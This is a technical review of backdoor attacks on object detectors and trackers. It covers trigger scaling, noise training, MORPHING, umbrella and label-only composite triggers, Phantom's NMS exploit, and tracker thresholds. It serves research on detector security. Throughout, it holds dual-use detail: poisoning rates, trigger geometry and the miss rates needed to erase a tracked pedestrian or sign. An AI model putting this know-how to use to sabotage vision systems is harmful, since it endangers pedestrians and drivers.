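A backdoor that works with triggers pasted into image files may fail when the same trigger is in front of a camera. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the usual digital poisoning did not produce effective attacks on real traffic signs and vehicles, although it does work against image classifiers. Researchers have tried to fix this by varying the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training, by simulating bad weather, and by training on photographs of real triggers. In a comparison from January 2026, the best attack hid 93% to 98% of traffic signs with pasted triggers and 60% to 85% with real triggers.

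### What a camera does to a patch

A pasted patch often has the same number of pixels in every image, but a real one shrinks with distance. A flat object facing the camera has a width in pixels of

w = f · W / Z

where W is its real width, Z is its distance and f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For an image 640 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, f is about 554. Suppose a stop sign is 75 centimetres wide and has a 7.5-centimetre sticker on it. At 30 metres the sign is 14 pixels wide and the sticker 1.4. The sticker only reaches 4 pixels, the smallest trigger that Dunnett and colleagues use, at about 10 metres. As with the T-shirt, a car may therefore start braking before the trigger has any effect. A sharper camera extends the range, but only if the software doesn't shrink the image before detection.

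Turning the sticker by an angle θ narrows it further, multiplying its apparent width by cos θ, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide. Sunlight, printer ink and camera settings also change its colour. A pasted blue square has identical pixel values in every training image, so the detector may learn to respond to exactly that blue, which a printed square will rarely match.

Liu and colleagues explain why such changes can break a backdoor. Different parts of a detector's feature maps process different positions in the image, and different levels process objects of different sizes. Rotating the trigger changes the direction of its edges, and the convolutional layers are highly sensitive to edge direction. A detector trained on only one version of the trigger may therefore link only that version to the attack.

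These problems are probably milder in image classification, where the object often fills most of the picture. This may be why digital poisoning carries over better there.

### Scaling the trigger to the object

Qian and colleagues, in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, started with distance. They wanted YOLOv5 to miss people, and their trigger was a picture of a face. Their attacker controls the training data and the training procedure. For each person to be hidden, the altered image is

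x̂ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · A(P, t)

where x is the original image, t is the trigger picture and A resizes it to fit a region P on the person. The width and height of P are proportional to those of the person's box, so someone close to the camera gets a large face and someone far away a small one. With λ = 1, the face completely replaces the pixels underneath. The new annotation labels the person as background and gives the box zero width and height.

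In tests with digital triggers on COCO at a poisoning rate of 10%, a fixed-size trigger of 20 pixels hid 50% of people, one of 120 pixels hid 31%, and the scaled trigger hid 86%. Scaling had little effect on clean images, where average precision for "person" was between 74 and 76 in all cases. The scaled trigger still hid 78% of people at a poisoning rate of 2%, but only 58% at 1%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Qian and colleagues don't state whether the test triggers for the fixed-size backdoors also had a fixed size. If those triggers scaled with the person, the low rates show that a fixed-size backdoor fails at unfamiliar sizes, which is the relevant problem in front of a camera, but they don't show that it fails at the size it was trained on. The comparison attack also looks weak, because their repeat of the 2022 BadDet attack hid only 20% of people, whereas Chan and colleagues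 had hidden 57% on COCO with YOLOv3 and twice the poisoning rate.

Qian and colleagues also tried four simpler methods from image classification, each of which varies only one property of the poisoned images, such as brightness or rotation. These hid between 17% and 24% of people.

### Training on the most harmful noise

Scaling the trigger doesn't help against blur, rain or glare. Simulating every kind of disturbance would take too long, so Qian and colleagues search for the disturbances that harm the backdoor most and train on those. The procedure has two steps. In the first, the detector stays fixed while the attacker looks for a change Δ to the trigger's pixels that maximises

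L_v(x̂ + Δ, x̂) − L_y(x̂ + Δ, y)

L_v measures how much Δ changes the detector's internal features at three depths of the network. L_y is the ordinary detection loss against the true annotations y. Subtracting L_y favours noise that makes the detector find the hidden person again and leaves the other objects recognisable. In the second step, the attacker trains the detector to miss the person despite this noise. The attacker is using the same kind of search that ordinary adversarial training uses to make detectors more reliable, but to strengthen the backdoor against such noise.

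The table shows the share of people hidden when simulated disturbances affect COCO images with digital triggers.

| Simulated disturbance | Scaled trigger only | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 84% | 86% |
| Strong random noise | 48% | 67% |
| Moderate motion blur | 76% | 81% |
| Strong motion blur | 21% | 34% |
| Heaviest rain | 69% | 76% |
| Colour saturation reduced to 80% | 55% | 68% |
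| Colour saturation reduced to 20% | 25% | 45% |
| Colour saturation raised to 120% | 16% | 38% |

Noise training helped in every case, but strong blur still made the attack fail most of the time. Colour had a surprisingly large effect. A one-fifth drop in saturation, which haze could cause, weakened the backdoor more than the heaviest rain did. The effect of raising saturation is harder to interpret because the increase also lowered the clean detector's mAP from about 53 to 40.

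It is also unclear which part of the noise training matters. Removing L_v lowered the success rate to 80%, and removing L_y raised it to 87%. But the figures for the complete method are identical to those for the detector without noise training, so at least one of these entries is probably wrong.

Thermal cameras avoid the colour problem because they record heat. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used temperature as the trigger for detectors that work on thermal images. The attack's best success rate was 98.4% at a real traffic intersection and a car park, about the same as its best digital result of 98.2%.

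### Rendered people and nine videos

Before filming anything, Qian and colleagues rendered people in T-shirts with the face trigger in 3D virtual scenes, where they could change one condition at a time. At simulated distances of 2, 7 and 12 metres, the noise-trained detector missed 100%, 83% and 79% of the people, while the ordinary backdoored detector missed 92%, 17% and 13%. Turning the wearer by 60 degrees lowered the miss rates more than distance did, to 29% for the noise-trained detector and 4% for the ordinary one. All these percentages are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images.

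For the physical test, they printed the face on a T-shirt and filmed it with a phone in an indoor corridor and on a rooftop. The table gives the average share of misses over three videos per setting.

| Setting | Clean detector | Ordinary backdoor | With noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, sunny day | 3% | 15% | 59% |
| Rooftop, sun | 2% | 5% | 53% |
| Rooftop, rain | 1% | 5% | 69% |

The clean detector's low rates show that the scenes alone cause few misses. Outdoors, the ordinary backdoor worked only slightly better than no backdoor.

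The shirt worked better in rain than in sun, but the difference probably comes more from the individual videos than from the weather. Results for the noise-trained detector ranged from 36% to 78%, and both extremes came from the same rooftop. Strong sunlight may also have washed out the print, since brighter light weakened the attack in the rendered scenes too.

Even the improved backdoor does much worse here than with digital triggers. It hid the wearer in an average of 60% of frames, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the wearer about 12 times a second. Ma and colleagues used an ordinary cartoon-bear shirt that hid its wearer in about 98% of frames. They had trained on photographs of people wearing the real shirt, whereas Qian and colleagues pasted a picture onto people in existing photographs. The shirts, detectors and scenes also differed, so this comparison can't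 prove that real photographs made the difference, but it suggests that simulated weather is a poor substitute for them.

### Averaging success over the whole image

Distance isn't the only thing an attacker can't control. A trigger that affects the whole scene may appear anywhere in the picture, and a test that always puts it in the same corner hides this problem. In DETOUR (April 2026), Liu and colleagues therefore test 144 positions. They start in the top-left corner of a 640 by 640 image and move the trigger in steps of 50 pixels, which gives 12 columns and 12 rows. They then calculate the average

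(ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASR₁₄₄) / 144

where each term is the success rate at one position. They call this average the trigger radiating effect, because a backdoor trained at one position also works at nearby ones.

The simple patch from the global relabelling attack shows why the average matters. Its success rate was 85.2% in the corner used in training but averaged 4.5% over all positions, or 3.9% without that corner. Clean detectors also occasionally label an object "person" by mistake, and one such label counts as a success, so the patch may have had almost no effect in most of the picture.

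Small shifts in the patch's position barely reduced the attack's success. In a related test with a fainter patch, success near the corner stayed at about 83% whether the patch moved in steps of two, three or four pixels. Larger patches worked over a wider area. Within an 80-pixel square around the corner, average success rose from 13% for a 10-pixel patch to 51% for a 50-pixel one.

Training at two positions instead of one raised the average over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions. This suggested training at many positions as the remedy.

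### A mug from many sides

DETOUR replaces the patch with photographs of a mug, which Liu and colleagues took while moving the camera around it. In the published procedure, each pass through the training data uses one randomly chosen view. For every poisoned image, the program pastes the mug at a random size and position and changes the annotations to suit the attack's goal. The researchers avoid very small mugs, which tend to get lost as the network reduces the image's resolution, and very large ones, which cover too much of the scene.

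The table compares the mug with the simple patch on DETR. Both triggers are digital and 50 pixels wide in the test.

| Goal | Patch, trained corner | Patch, average | Mug, same corner | Mug, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel every object as "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Shift every label to the next class | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Invent objects of one class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
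| Invent objects of any class | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Hide one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hide every object | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

With a 70-pixel trigger, the average over all six goals fell from 91% to 87% for the mug and stayed at about 19% for the patch. The mug backdoor lowered clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by up to about two points for five of the goals, and by eight points for inventing objects of any class.

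The mug appeared all over the image during training and the patch did not, so the comparison doesn't show that a mug is a better trigger than a patch. A fairer test would train the detector with a plain coloured square at random sizes and positions, but Liu and colleagues didn't report one. Chan and colleagues had already found in 2022 that random positions hardly weakened their attacks on Faster R-CNN, so random placement may account for most of the gain.

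The attacker also needs a great deal of control over training. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the whole training process, and they poisoned 30% of the images to make the detector relabel objects and 70% to make it miss them.

It is also unclear which dataset *DETOUR* used. The paper names COCO, but class names such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike" belong to VOC. It reports 12,608 people in the dataset, whereas COCO's training images contain more than 250,000. Ten passes through the data took under 13 minutes on one graphics card, which would require processing about 1,500 images a second if the dataset were COCO. If the experiments used VOC, the detector had to distinguish only 20 classes instead of 80.

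### No real mug in front of a camera

Liu and colleagues describe DETOUR as a practical attack for real deployments, but they trained and tested the detector with pasted pictures of a mug, not a real mug in front of a camera. A pasted mug casts no shadow, doesn't change colour with the lighting in the room, and is never partly hidden by other objects. Liu and colleagues also describe only one set of mug pictures, so the test views may be the same ones that the detector saw during training.

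The test sizes are also large. With the 640-pixel camera described earlier, a mug 10 centimetres wide fills 50 pixels at a distance of 1.1 metres and 70 pixels at 0.8 metres. At 10 metres it would fill only 5 to 6 pixels. The results therefore apply to a mug on a desk in front of a webcam, but are weak evidence about one held by someone across a street.

The closest physical evidence for this approach is the basketball trigger in *Detector Collapse*. It also had varied training pictures, and it worked in about 75% of frames. A mug could work less often because it is smaller and its handle is visible from only some sides.

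Nor did Liu and colleagues test other mugs, which might set off the backdoor in every office kitchen.

### Inserting photographs of triggered objects

Doan and colleagues tested several detector designs in more realistic conditions, using videos from moving cars and drones. The detectors had to recognise traffic signs or vehicles, and real objects in the scenes served as triggers. When the usual digital poisoning failed in these videos, they developed an attack called MORPHING.

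MORPHING starts with photographs of objects that carry a real trigger, such as a road sign with a sticker on it. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the attack divides each training scene into a grid and inserts these photographs into empty cells. The detector therefore trains on the sticker as a camera records it, with real colours and shading, on a real sign. Photographing a few signs takes much less work than filming and annotating whole street scenes.

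The poisoning rate in MORPHING is the chance that an empty cell receives an object, so it isn't comparable with the share of altered images in other attacks. With ten empty cells and a rate of 30%, an image gets three extra signs on average, and 97% of such images get at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

MORPHING needs empty space in the image, which is easy to find on a country road but not in a crowded market. Anyone who checks the images might also notice an object in an implausible place, such as a stop sign in the sky. Dunnett and colleagues criticise the method for depending on sparse scenes and on a separate collection of objects to insert.

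Doan and colleagues call the attack "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. They report that it also works when the poisoned images have correct annotations, or when the triggers in those images are invisible. In their published videos, the detector labels eight kinds of sign, including stop, give way, keep left and 80 km/h, as a 110 km/h speed limit when the trigger is present. It also labels cars as motorcycles. In a second set of videos, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* (2024), the detector fails to detect six kinds of sign.

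Relabelling a stop sign as a 110 km/h sign is potentially worse than hiding it, because the car may speed up as well as fail to stop. But a car that checks signs against a map could flag a motorway speed limit at a town junction as suspect.

### From pasted squares to real stickers

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect remains when the trigger is physical instead of digital. They trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset with pasted blue squares, except that MORPHING inserts whole objects. They then tested the detectors on new images with pasted squares and on Doan and colleagues' images of real signs with a real blue square on them. The real square was high on the sign, low, or in both places.

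The table shows the share of signs that each attack hid, averaged over these positions. BadDet+ is Dunnett and colleagues' attack with the added training penalty.

| Detector | BadDet+, pasted | BadDet+, real | MORPHING, pasted | MORPHING, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 13% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 13% | 8% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 64% | 55% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 54% | 51% |

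BadDet+'s success rate fell by between 13 and 34 percentage points. An attack that deleted the signs' boxes without the penalty kept a smaller share of its success than BadDet+ did on every detector.

The real signs were easy to detect. One of the older attacks hid only 0.5% of them from Faster R-CNN, and that detector correctly found nearly all the others. Distance and poor light therefore don't explain many of BadDet+'s successes. They don't explain its failures well either, because a sticker on an easily recognised sign should usually be visible. Sticker size may explain some of the failures, since Dunnett and colleagues never pasted a square wider than 24 pixels, and a sticker on a sign close to the camera could be wider.

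An attacker doesn't need to know where the sticker will be. When Dunnett and colleagues trained BadDet+ with squares at random positions, it hid 62% to 77% of the real signs. Random positions worked slightly better than fixed ones on three detectors and worse only on DINO.

### Real signs that kept their labels

Relabelling seemed to transfer better only when measured by ASR. On Faster R-CNN, the 2022 BadDet attack had an ASR of 96% with pasted squares and 94% with real ones. But the detector still reported the original class for 99% of the real signs, so at most 1% of them were truly relabelled. The table gives the possible range of this share for each attack, calculated from ASR and TDR on the real signs.

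| Detector | BadDet | BadDet+ | MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0–19% | 41–56% | 0–17% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0–1% | 63–73% | 0–16% |
| DINO | 58–78% | 63–81% | 8–42% |
| YOLOv5 | 60–78% | 37–68% | 44–70% |

BadDet+ clearly worked best on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. The simpler attack did nearly as well on DINO and probably did better on YOLOv5. An attacker who can only supply data therefore still has a good chance of relabelling real signs on those two detectors, but this result depends on a high poisoning rate.

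### Why MORPHING did worse in the re-test

The re-test results are hard to reconcile with Doan and colleagues' description of their attack. Unfamiliar test signs are unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the images came from their own collection. A low poisoning rate is also unlikely to explain it, since raising the rate made little difference.

Dunnett and colleagues, though, changed MORPHING's disappearance attack so that it had to hide any sign, which is harder than hiding a chosen kind. Their labels also group signs into broad types, while Doan and colleagues' videos show particular signs changing into one speed limit. Busy street scenes in the Mapillary images may have left fewer empty cells. Finally, Dunnett and colleagues count the signs that keep their original label. By that stricter measure, a video in which a "110" box appears on a stop sign may not count as a complete success.

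MORPHING's better results in the re-test also came with a large loss of accuracy on clean images. On DINO, where it hid 55% of the real signs, clean mAP fell from 59 to 41.

Yet the re-test supports the idea behind MORPHING. Its disappearance rates changed by less than 10 points between pasted and real triggers. Its relabelling ASR was higher on real signs for all four detectors, rising from 60% to 77% on FCOS and from 22% to 42% on DINO. One would expect this from an attack that trains on photographs of real triggers. Dunnett and colleagues avoided such photographs because somebody has to collect them, so it is unknown how many real signs BadDet+ would hide if its training images included some.

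## Triggers made of two objects together

A backdoor can also respond to two ordinary objects in a particular arrangement, such as a person under an umbrella. The attacker needs no sticker or special shirt, and some versions of the attack require only false annotations. In videos of a real umbrella, one such backdoor hid the person in 92% to 100% of frames. But the same arrangement also occurs without the attacker, and about 1.5% of the ordinary photographs in COCO meet this backdoor's trigger condition.

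### An umbrella and a traffic light

Lin, Xu and colleagues trained YOLOv3 to report a traffic light when somebody holds an umbrella overhead (*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, 2020). They define "overhead" using the annotated boxes. The umbrella's centre must lie above the top of the person's box, and the person's centre must lie between the umbrella's left and right edges. The boxes must have an IoU above 0.07. The person's box must also have 0.6 to 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, which excludes most cases where one is much further from the camera than the other.

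They tried seven triggers on three datasets. The right-hand column gives mAP against the attacker's annotations, measured on unedited test photographs that contain the trigger.

| Objects together | Reported as | Dataset | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under an umbrella | Traffic light | COCO | 76.9 |
| Person walking a dog | Stop sign | COCO | 75.0 |
| Cake and knife | Bowl | COCO | 64.5 |
| Chair and dining table | Bicycle | VOC | 69.7 |
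| Person walking a dog | Motorbike | VOC | 65.4 |
| Person with a tie | Hot dog | ILSVRC | 55.1 |
| Keyboard and mouse | Toaster | ILSVRC | 52.1 |

Lin and colleagues call these attack success rates, although the figures are not shares of objects. Clean mAP fell by at most 2.2 points. They took a few photographs of a person with an umbrella for the physical test and report that these activated the backdoor.

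The attacker can create training examples by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. In image classifiers, this taught the network to respond to the edge of the pasted piece instead of the combination of objects. Lin and colleagues corrected this by adding pasted images of two objects of the same class, with their correct label, so that the edge no longer predicted the label. Detectors did not need pasted images, because COCO already contains many photographs of people under umbrellas. Relabelling those photographs worked slightly better than pasting, with an mAP of 76.9 against 72.7.

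### Changing nothing except the labels

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, consider a dishonest annotation company that can change labels but not images. Their trigger is a set of classes that appear together, in any position. In COCO they chose person, car and traffic light, which appear together in about 1.5% of the training images, and deleted the label "traffic light" from those images.

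Chen and colleagues present their attack as the first backdoor that leaves images untouched, but Lin and colleagues had already trained detectors on unedited photographs with false annotations, although they assumed that the attacker runs the training. Chen and colleagues tested only classifiers that list the classes in an image without drawing boxes, and left detectors to future work.

The two backdoored classifiers missed the traffic light in 89% and 96% of the test images in which a clean classifier had found it. These figures exclude the images in which the clean classifiers missed the light, which made up 10% and 37% of the images with all three classes.

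Chen and colleagues compared triggers made of two to six classes, each with 280 poisoned images, and the success rate fell as the number of classes grew. When the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light together, a photograph with only the car and the light keeps its correct labels, so it trains the classifier to report the light. The more classes a trigger has, the more photographs in the training set contain some of them but not all.

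### Where the umbrella has to be

CIS-BA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, brings position back in and needs only false annotations. The attacker first looks for a class that often touches the class under attack, using the score

J = (share of pairs whose boxes overlap) + (average IoU of the pairs)

An umbrella scores well with "person" because people usually hold umbrellas close to their bodies. The attacker then writes the arrangement as a set of inequalities between the two objects' bounding boxes. Every arrangement that satisfies them should activate the backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues call this range of arrangements a continuous interaction space.

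For an umbrella held overhead, there are three conditions:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.
- The left edge of the person's box lies between the umbrella's left and right edges.
- The right edge of the person's box does too.

Suppose the umbrella's box runs from 200 to 320 pixels across the image and from 100 to 160 down it. A woman whose box runs from 225 to 295 across, with its top edge at 130, meets all three conditions. She no longer meets all three if she stretches out an arm until her box reaches 325, or if she lowers the umbrella until its top is below the top of her head.

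The conditions describe positions in the image, so the person doesn't have to be holding the umbrella. They also cover someone sitting under a beach parasol, or a stranger far behind the umbrella whose box falls within its width. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues found 3,645 valid pairs in 1,779 COCO images, about two per image.

The attacker runs this test on the whole training set and, for every valid pair, deletes the person's box or changes its label to "stop sign". The attacker can also alter both objects, such as by relabelling the person and hiding the umbrella.

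### Results with a real umbrella

Zhao and colleagues measured attack success only on their nine videos of real people and umbrellas, and used COCO to check clean accuracy. In six videos, the umbrella stays overhead while the light, distance or viewing angle changes. In the other three, the person moves the umbrella in and out of valid positions. The table gives the average share of valid frames in which the attack worked.

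| Effect | YOLOv3, umbrella overhead | YOLOv8, umbrella overhead | YOLOv3, umbrella moving | YOLOv8, umbrella moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person labelled "stop sign" | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Person missed | 99.7% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Person and umbrella both relabelled | Not tested | Not tested | 99.99% | Not tested |
| Person relabelled, umbrella missed | Not tested | Not tested | 97.8% | Not tested |
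| Both missed | Not tested | Not tested | 95.4% | Not tested |

These rates are as high as those of the T-shirt attack, even though the attacker took no photographs of the umbrella. COCO already contains images of hundreds of umbrellas in different colours and weather, so the detector learned a general category instead of one garment. The attack also worked with a second person and a second umbrella, though the second umbrella gave the lowest rates, between 92% and 96%.

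The viewing angle mattered little. In one video where the person turns all the way around, the attack still worked in at least 95.7% of frames. An umbrella is visible above the person's head from every side, whereas a print on a shirt goes out of view when the wearer turns.

Distance may matter more beyond the 17 metres that Zhao and colleagues filmed. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, with finer grids for smaller objects. On the 40 by 40 grid, the scores changed for the person under the umbrella but not for two people nearby. On the 80 by 80 grid, the scores didn't change, probably because each cell's prediction draws on too small a part of the image to include both objects. People far enough away to depend on the fine grid might therefore still be detected.

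### How Phantom uses NMS

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap of two objects as the trigger. The attack also exploits non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. In the paper's main illustration, a person overlapping a sheep makes the detector report a dog.

During training, the sheep gets a second box labelled "dog", a little to the right of its own. An extra loss term trains the detector to give the person the highest confidence, the sheep the next highest and the false dog the lowest. Adding this term requires the attacker to control training, which CIS-BA does not require.

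Suppose all three boxes have the same height and are 100 pixels wide. The person's runs from 0 to 100, the sheep's from 30 to 130 and the dog's from 60 to 160. Neighbouring boxes then have an IoU of 0.54, while the person and the dog have only 0.25. With an NMS limit of 0.5, this happens:

1. Without the person, the sheep's box deletes the dog's, and the output is correct.
2. With the person, the person's box deletes the sheep's. It overlaps the dog's box too little to delete it, so the detector reports a person and a dog.

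The attacker produces the other effects by changing the extra boxes. If the second box is also labelled "sheep", the sheep seems to move to the right. If there is no second box, the sheep disappears. To invent an object, the attacker adds two boxes, one labelled "sheep" and one labelled "dog", and both can remain once the original is gone.

The person's position also matters in this example. If the person stands on the right, with a box from 60 to 160, that box deletes the other two, and the sheep disappears instead of becoming a dog. *Phantom* lists high sensitivity to the trigger's size and location as a limitation. The attack also fails on detectors without NMS, such as DETR.

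The attack also depends on NMS comparing boxes of different classes. Many programs run NMS separately for each class. A "person" box then can't delete a "sheep" box, so the false dog would appear on ordinary sheep. Huo and colleagues conclude that changing the NMS rule is not enough to stop the attack, but the variants they compare differ in how they measure overlap or reduce scores. They describe the results without giving success rates.

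### Phantom's results

The table covers four recent versions of YOLO (v8, v9, v11 and v12), tested on dataset images. The right-hand column compares each backdoored detector's AP for the victim class on COCO with a clean detector's.

| Effect | Success on COCO | Success on VOC | Change in AP for the victim class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 82–89% | 91–98% | −0.5 to +1.3 points |
| Shifted box | 78–83% | 93–95% | −10.5 to −12.1 points |
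| Invented object | 78–89% | 93–96% | −15.0 to −19.3 points |
| Disappearance | 82–88% | 95–97% | −2.1 to +0.4 points |

The victim class's AP drops by 10 to 19 points only in the two attacks that add extra boxes of that class, and these drops are damage to ordinary detection. Huo and colleagues treat a low AP for the victim class as good for the attacker, as if every test image contained a trigger. Most of the images must have had no trigger, because AP hardly changes in the relabelling attack even though that attack succeeds more than 80% of the time. mAP barely reflects the damage because it is an average over 80 classes.

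The COCO tests were also small. All 16 success rates correspond to whole numbers out of 65, so chance alone could shift each by about nine percentage points.

Huo and colleagues used real cars and pedestrians for outdoor demonstrations. When a person overlapped a car, the detector labelled the person "pizza" or missed them. They write that the disappearance was stable across viewpoints and distances, but they give only example pictures, not rates.

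A rough calculation suggests that NMS alone may not cause this effect. Seen from the front, a car is about 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall standing directly in front of it has an IoU of about 0.27 with the car. Moving the person closer to the camera raises this to at most 0.33, so an NMS threshold of 0.5 would not delete the person's box. Either the threshold was much lower, or the network had learned to lower the person's score whenever a car was behind them.

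### Accidental activation

Triggers of this kind are hard to find in the training data or the scene. CIS-BA's poisoned photographs contain nothing unusual, so a program that looks for pasted patches would find nothing. The false annotations are still visible, although missing boxes would attract less attention than false labels, as in other attacks. Software that scans finished models has become better at detecting such backdoors since 2020. Two scanners of that time missed Lin and colleagues' composite backdoors in classifiers, but *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes one that flagged such a backdoor in a small image classifier.

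The drawback is that ordinary scenes can activate the backdoor by accident. CIS-BA's umbrella condition holds in 1,779 of 118,287 COCO training images, or about one in 66. If the 5,000 validation images are similar, about 75 of them also activate the backdoor. This barely affects mAP, because the valid pairs involve at most 1.4% of COCO's annotated people. But on a rainy street, the detector would miss nearly everyone with an umbrella overhead. A developer who tested it in the rain would notice the missed detections, but might first attribute them to the weather or to umbrellas hiding people's heads.

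An attacker who changes only annotations can't avoid accidental triggering by choosing a rare arrangement. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger, which is about 1,060 images in COCO. If a camera analysed one image per second and its scenes were as varied as COCO's, a trigger that common would appear by accident about 780 times a day. The 0.9% threshold comes from one video and one detector, so other triggers may need fewer images.

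Chen and colleagues' trigger is worse in this respect, because people, cars and traffic lights appear together at almost every city junction. A detector that missed the light there would perform badly in ordinary use. Their reported loss of 0.5 points in mAP, averaged over 80 classes, could come entirely from a 40-point loss for "traffic light". Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, similarly criticise label-only attacks in general, arguing that the poisoning rate these attacks need noticeably lowers clean accuracy.

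Attackers who can add their own images have a wider choice of object pairs. Chen and colleagues pasted television screens into photographs of cars, a combination that rarely occurs, and poisoned 4% of the training set. The car's label then disappeared in 92% of similar test images. This was a digital test on a classifier. To use the trigger physically, someone would have to put a television next to a car, which would make the attack much easier to notice.

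The attacker also has less control over a trigger made of two separate objects. A person carrying an umbrella can keep it in roughly the right place. With Phantom, a pedestrian and a parked car may overlap from one camera position but not from another, and if the camera is in a moving car, the overlap changes from frame to frame. Such a trigger is better suited to making a detector fail around pedestrians in general than to hiding a particular person at a particular moment.

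## Video streams and object tracking

Surveillance systems and cars rarely act on a single frame. A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into one path per object, called a track. It starts a track only after several detections and keeps it through short gaps in detection. A backdoor that hides a person in 95% of frames will therefore usually stop a new track from starting, but often fails to erase an existing one. Other backdoors attack the tracker itself, and most measured results for them come from digital triggers.

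### How a tracker uses detections

Most multi-object trackers run an object detector on every frame and link the boxes across frames, according to *BankTweak* (2025). Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. For each track, a Kalman filter (a method for combining predictions with noisy measurements) estimates the object's position and speed and predicts where its box will be in the next frame. The tracker then pairs predicted boxes with detected ones, usually by IoU, and uses each matched detection to correct the estimate.

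The tracker starts a track once the detector has kept finding a new object for H frames (the hit count). It deletes a track after R frames without a match (the reserved age). One published recommendation is 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often use smaller values, and they also tested H = 2 with R = 5.

### Hiding somebody in 95% of frames

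Suppose a T-shirt hides its wearer in 95% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. In one second of video (30 frames), the detector still finds the wearer about 1.5 times on average. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to start a track, the chance that the detector finds the wearer in three given consecutive frames is 0.05³, or 0.000125. The tracker deletes an existing track only after the detector misses the wearer in R consecutive frames.

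| Share of frames in which the person is hidden | Three given frames all detect the person | Five given frames all miss | Sixty given frames all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.4% | 7.8% | Practically 0 |
| 95% | 0.0125% | 77% | 4.6% |
| 98% | 0.0008% | 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 95% | 55% |

The longer the wearer stays in view, the more likely the tracker is to pick them up. If the backdoor hides the wearer in 95% of frames, the average wait for three detections in a row is about 8,400 frames, or 4.7 minutes of video. If it hides them in 60% of frames, the average wait is 24 frames, or less than a second, so the backdoor is almost useless against this tracker.

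The same rules have the opposite effect for an attacker who invents objects. Once a phantom has lasted long enough to start a track, the tracker keeps that track for up to two seconds after the trigger leaves view.

### A person whom the tracker already follows

A person may take off a jacket and reveal the trigger shirt, or open an umbrella in the middle of the road. The tracker is already following this person, and with R = 60 it keeps predicting a position for two seconds after the last detection. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in that time, so it may start braking before the track expires.

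Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98% to erase a tracked object. They get this figure from 59/60, and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) still cites it, but it is only a rough guide. An attack that works in 98% of frames has a 30% chance of causing the necessary 60 misses in a row in a given two-second period. With more time, a lower rate is enough. At 95%, 60 misses in a row occur about every 14 seconds on average. An attacker may have that long to hide somebody standing near a security camera, but not a pedestrian in front of a car.

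The best T-shirt and umbrella backdoors have exceeded a 98% success rate, at least in their own test videos. In 2019, no adversarial patch came close to that rate in front of a real camera.

Attackers can also exploit the tracker's predictions. Jia and colleagues used adversarial patches to remove a car's box and create a similar one slightly to the side. They choose the shift δ that solves

max M(box + δ, track), with M ≤ λ

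where M is the mismatch between the box and the track, and λ is the largest mismatch the tracker accepts. The false box still matches the track but gives it a false sideways speed. When the real box returns, it is too far from the predicted position to match. In digital tests on 20 driving clips, this worked almost every time after three altered frames, while simply erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time.

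These were not backdoors, but a backdoor that shifts boxes could have the same effect. The shifted-box version of the *Phantom* attack is a natural candidate, though its published success rates come from still images.

### Why neighbouring frames fail together

Consecutive frames in real video are not independent. At 30 frames per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 5 centimetres between frames, so the trigger's size, angle and lighting hardly change, and detections tend to cluster.

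In ten seconds of video, or 300 frames, the detector might find the wearer 15 times. If those detections are scattered at random, the chance of three in a row is about 2.9%. But if they occur in consecutive frames while the wearer turns away from the camera, the tracker certainly starts a track, even with H = 6. With R = 60, the track lasts about 2.3 seconds, although the detector found the wearer for only half a second. The T-shirt videos contain such turns, and Ma and colleagues report that the detectors find the wearer when the bear is out of view.

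Clustering also helps the attacker. The other 285 frames must include at least 143 consecutive misses, which is more than enough to delete an older track. If misses were independent from frame to frame, an attack with a 95% success rate would seldom do this within two seconds. A single percentage is therefore not enough to predict what a tracker will do, because the order of the misses matters as much as their number.

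### Trackers that follow one chosen object

A single-object tracker receives a box around its target in the first frame and has to find that target in all later frames. The target can be anything, so an attacker has no class label to change.

Many of these trackers are Siamese networks, which process two image crops with the same weights. The template is a crop around the target in the first frame and usually stays the same for the whole video. The search region is a larger crop from the current frame, centred on the last predicted position. The network compares the features of the two crops, scores candidate boxes in the search region and adjusts the best one.

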